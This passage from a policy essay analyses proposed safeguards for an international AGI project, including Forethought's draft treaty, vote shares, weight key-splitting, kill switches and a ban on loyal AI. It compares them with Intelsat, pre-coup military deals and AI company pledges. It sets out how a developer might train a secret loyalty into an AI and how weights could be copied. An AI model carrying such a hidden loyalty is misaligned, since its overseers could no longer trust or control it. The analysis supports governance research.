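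But the clause would take effect only after somebody had won, when the winner had most to gain from breaking it. Signing early gives rivals a reason to agree but doesn't solve this commitment problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that such promises are very hard to make credible. It predicts that AI will help countries reach binding agreements, but that help might come too late if the winner already owned the AI that could provide it.

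### Forethought's draft treaty

Forethought attached a plain-English draft treaty to its January 2026 plan for an international project. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later. Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations only with the project's approval, and only if the project could check that they were not teaching it to automate AI research.

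According to a note in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the plan's author has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because they now give more weight to the possibility of a fairly muted intelligence explosion. The safeguards are still worth examining because any agreement of this kind would face the same difficulties.

The table lists the five main ones. The last three columns are inferences from how each safeguard would work, not Forethought's own assessment.

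| Safeguard | Who could most easily break it | When | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary rules, to be replaced within five years of AGI or by 2045 | The United States, by refusing to agree on new ones | At the deadline | Small if it is already far ahead |
| Two-thirds vote on major decisions | The United States, by acting without a vote | Once it can manage without partners | Loss of their money, chips and experts |
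| Model weights divided among the founders | Whoever runs a data centre, by copying the weights | While the AGI is running | Small if nobody notices |
| Switches that let every founder shut down the data centres | The host country, by disconnecting them | Before the others can react | Loss of the computers if the others act first |
| No AI loyal to one person or country | The developer, by training in a secret loyalty | Before deployment | Small unless auditors find it |

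The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would follow shares, except that companies couldn't vote. The United States could therefore take ordinary decisions alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and how to amend the treaty.

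That limit would fail if companies bought the entire 23%. At most 77% of the shares would then carry votes, and the United States would have at least 52/77 of them, or 67.5%, enough to take every major decision by itself. The limit would hold if countries bought more than one percentage point of the shares on sale. Forethought's proposal also prevents the United States from deciding alone by requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty leaves this condition out. Even if the limit held, the other members could never outvote the United States. They could only refuse to vote with it, and the United States could ignore their refusal, as Myanmar's elected government worked around the army's veto.

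### Which safeguards would work physically

Dividing the weights would be a real obstacle to a country that wanted to use them alone. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and dividing the key with a method such as Shamir's Secret Sharing, so that only a large enough group can recover it.

The method hides the key in a line or curve. Suppose the key is 7 and any two members should be able to recover it. The designer chooses a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each member one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, so two members can work out that it crosses the axis at 7. A single point could belong to a line that crosses the axis anywhere, so one member learns nothing about the key. To require six founders out of nine, the designer would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

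The mathematics is sound, but a computer has to unlock the weights to run the AGI. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States. If US officials copied the weights while they were unlocked, they would never need the other founders' parts of the key again. Chips that unlock the weights only inside the processor would make copying harder. But the United States would still have physical control of the machines and could take as long as it liked to break that protection, perhaps with an AGI's help.

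The switches are meant for use if the United States takes full control of the data centres after AGI arrives. Forethought admits that the United States could plausibly refuse to accept them. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. If the United States owned half, the others could punish it by destroying their half of the project's computing power. That would hurt a project with close rivals but might hardly matter to one that had already won.

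Founders would also have to use the switches in time. Soldiers could disconnect the equipment in an afternoon, so the other governments would need reliable alarms and would have to decide in advance when to act. They would have to be willing to destroy something enormously valuable while the United States could still retaliate. And if nine governments could each shut down the data centres, a hacker would need to break into only one government's systems.

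The loyalty rule would begin as a promise by the members, but it could become a physical safeguard if training worked. An AGI that refused to help any one country dominate the others would deprive a rule-breaker of its best tool. The members would first have to be sure the developer had trained it that way, and audits have so far been poor at finding secret loyalties. They could put engineers from several countries on the training team, which would make a secret loyalty harder to hide but would also give more people a chance to steal the weights.

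The voting rules and the deadline would work only if governments obeyed them. The treaty's trade penalties would do little to enforce them, because they are aimed at countries outside the project. Nobody could shut the United States out of trade in AI it already controlled.

Forethought's proposal includes the divided weights and the shared switches, but the draft treaty does not. A government that signed the draft as written would therefore get mostly promises. The main exception is that half of the computers would be on other founders' territory, where the United States could take them only by force. The other founders' hold on these computers would be a little like the Myanmar army's hold on the jade mines, but it would protect them much less if the United States had the only usable copy of the weights.

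### How the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat

The idea of replacing the rules later comes from Intelsat, the satellite organisation. By the early 1960s the United States had the technology and money to build a global system alone (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*). It wanted a quick success in the space race and the goodwill of developing countries, which it might have lost by imposing a system on them. In 1964 it offered its allies a temporary agreement on terms that favoured the United States, and promised to negotiate permanent terms later.

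The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. On 14 important matters, it also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5%, so the United States needed some European support. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) set a target of 1 January 1970 for permanent arrangements. It also kept the interim arrangements in force until the permanent ones were ready, so the country with the majority stood to gain from delay.

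The members missed the target by three years. The permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) required prior approval by two-thirds of the member states, which together had to hold at least two-thirds of the voting quotas. The United States held more than half of the quotas and could have blocked the agreement, but it accepted a 40% cap on its votes. Comsat, the American company that managed the system, gave up that role after a transition that lasted until 1979.

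So a country that was far ahead did keep a promise to share control. MacAskill and Hadshar's history suggests why the United States could accept this. Everyone had expected the American lead to shrink, and American negotiators had tried to make the temporary period as long as possible. They cared most about early choices, such as the type of satellite, and had made them by 1973. The United States also needed other countries to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies.

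An AGI project might face the opposite conditions, where its lead grows during the temporary period and it needs partners less each year. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that if American dominance increases, the United States may be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. Their comparison offers more encouragement about the years before AGI, when the United States would depend on its allies for chips even more than it depended on them for satellites.

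Forethought has a good reason for making the rules temporary. Its note on world government argues that people will design better institutions once they have thought about AGI for longer and can use it to help. But five years could be far too long, because the project might dominate the world well before the deadline if progress is as fast as Forethought fears.

The starting date could also cause trouble, because the five years would begin only when AI met the treaty's demanding definition of AGI. A project might gain decisive power before its system met that definition, and would have every reason to insist that the system still fell short. An expert committee would decide if necessary, so it would matter a great deal who appointed the experts.

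The draft does not say what happens if members miss the deadline. If the old rules continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States would again benefit from delay. If the rules lapsed, whoever had the computers and the weights would keep them. The members could instead agree on a default that the United States would dislike, such as an automatic cut in its votes to 40%. That would give it a reason to negotiate on time, as long as it still cared about the votes.

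### Agreements made before coups

Like rivals in an AGI race, officers planning a coup can't be sure who will end up in power, so they all have a reason to agree in advance to share it. Geddes warns that such agreements often can't be enforced once the officers hold power.

Argentina's officers made a deal before their 1976 coup that produced institutions so cumbersome that at times the government could hardly make decisions. But senior officers never completely lost the power to choose the president, even though their first president tried to back out of the deal. One plausible reason is that the other commanders still had troops of their own.

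Chile's other commanders also had troops, but Pinochet still became a strongman. The commanders had misjudged his character, while Brazil's officers had been right about Castello Branco's. An AGI project that relied on a chief executive's reputation for caution would also depend on having judged that person's character correctly.

The partners in a project would be safer if each kept something it could use without the leader's permission, such as its own computers and engineers. They would have to accept slower decisions, as the Argentine officers did. The delay could be dangerous in an emergency or a close race, and it would give an ambitious leader a respectable excuse for pushing the others aside.

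### What AI companies have promised in advance

AI companies have made some commitments before knowing who will build AGI, though the best-known ones fall well short of a handover. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first, provided it shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of when this would apply.

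The promise could make a race less dangerous, but it would also leave the AGI with a company that has fewer competitors to restrain it. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and as of December 2026 OpenAI is still competing with Anthropic. It could argue that nobody is close enough to AGI yet, or that Anthropic's values are too different. An outsider would find it hard to prove either claim wrong.

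Microsoft and OpenAI made a more precise arrangement in October 2025. Until then, OpenAI's board could decide on its own that the company had reached AGI, which would have limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end with that verification or in 2030, whichever came first.

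This protects one company from another and gives the public no control over AGI. It does address a problem that Forethought's treaty shares, since any promise that takes effect when AGI arrives needs someone outside the project to judge whether it has. But the two companies can change the contract whenever they both agree. They have renegotiated their partnership several times, and the panel may no longer have the same role in December 2026.

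In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These pledges are voluntary, and METR's work at Anthropic showed that a company may still limit what outside researchers can publish. These evaluators might be the first outsiders to learn that a project was close to AGI. They could warn a government if their agreement with the company allowed it, but they could not stop a training run or take away the weights.

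A company that broke such a pledge, or the White House accord, which is also voluntary, would damage its reputation and perhaps lose some staff. That may deter it while it needs customers and researchers.

Legislation would be harder for a project to abandon. For a project run by the US government, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that Congress give binding authority to a board of technical experts. The board could approve or refuse the training of new models and any expansion of what existing models are allowed to do. She also wants the project's leaders to plan from the start for what happens after AGI, and to prepare for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

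Congress could add the terms of a handover to the same law, including who would receive the weights, what would trigger the transfer and who would judge whether the trigger had occurred. The project's leaders could not repeal the law themselves, and breaking it would be a crime rather than only a policy dispute. A law-following AI would then have a reason to refuse to help them break it. Like a treaty, the law would protect the public only while officials were willing and able to enforce it. Congress would therefore need to give the board practical control over some of the computers as well as a vote.
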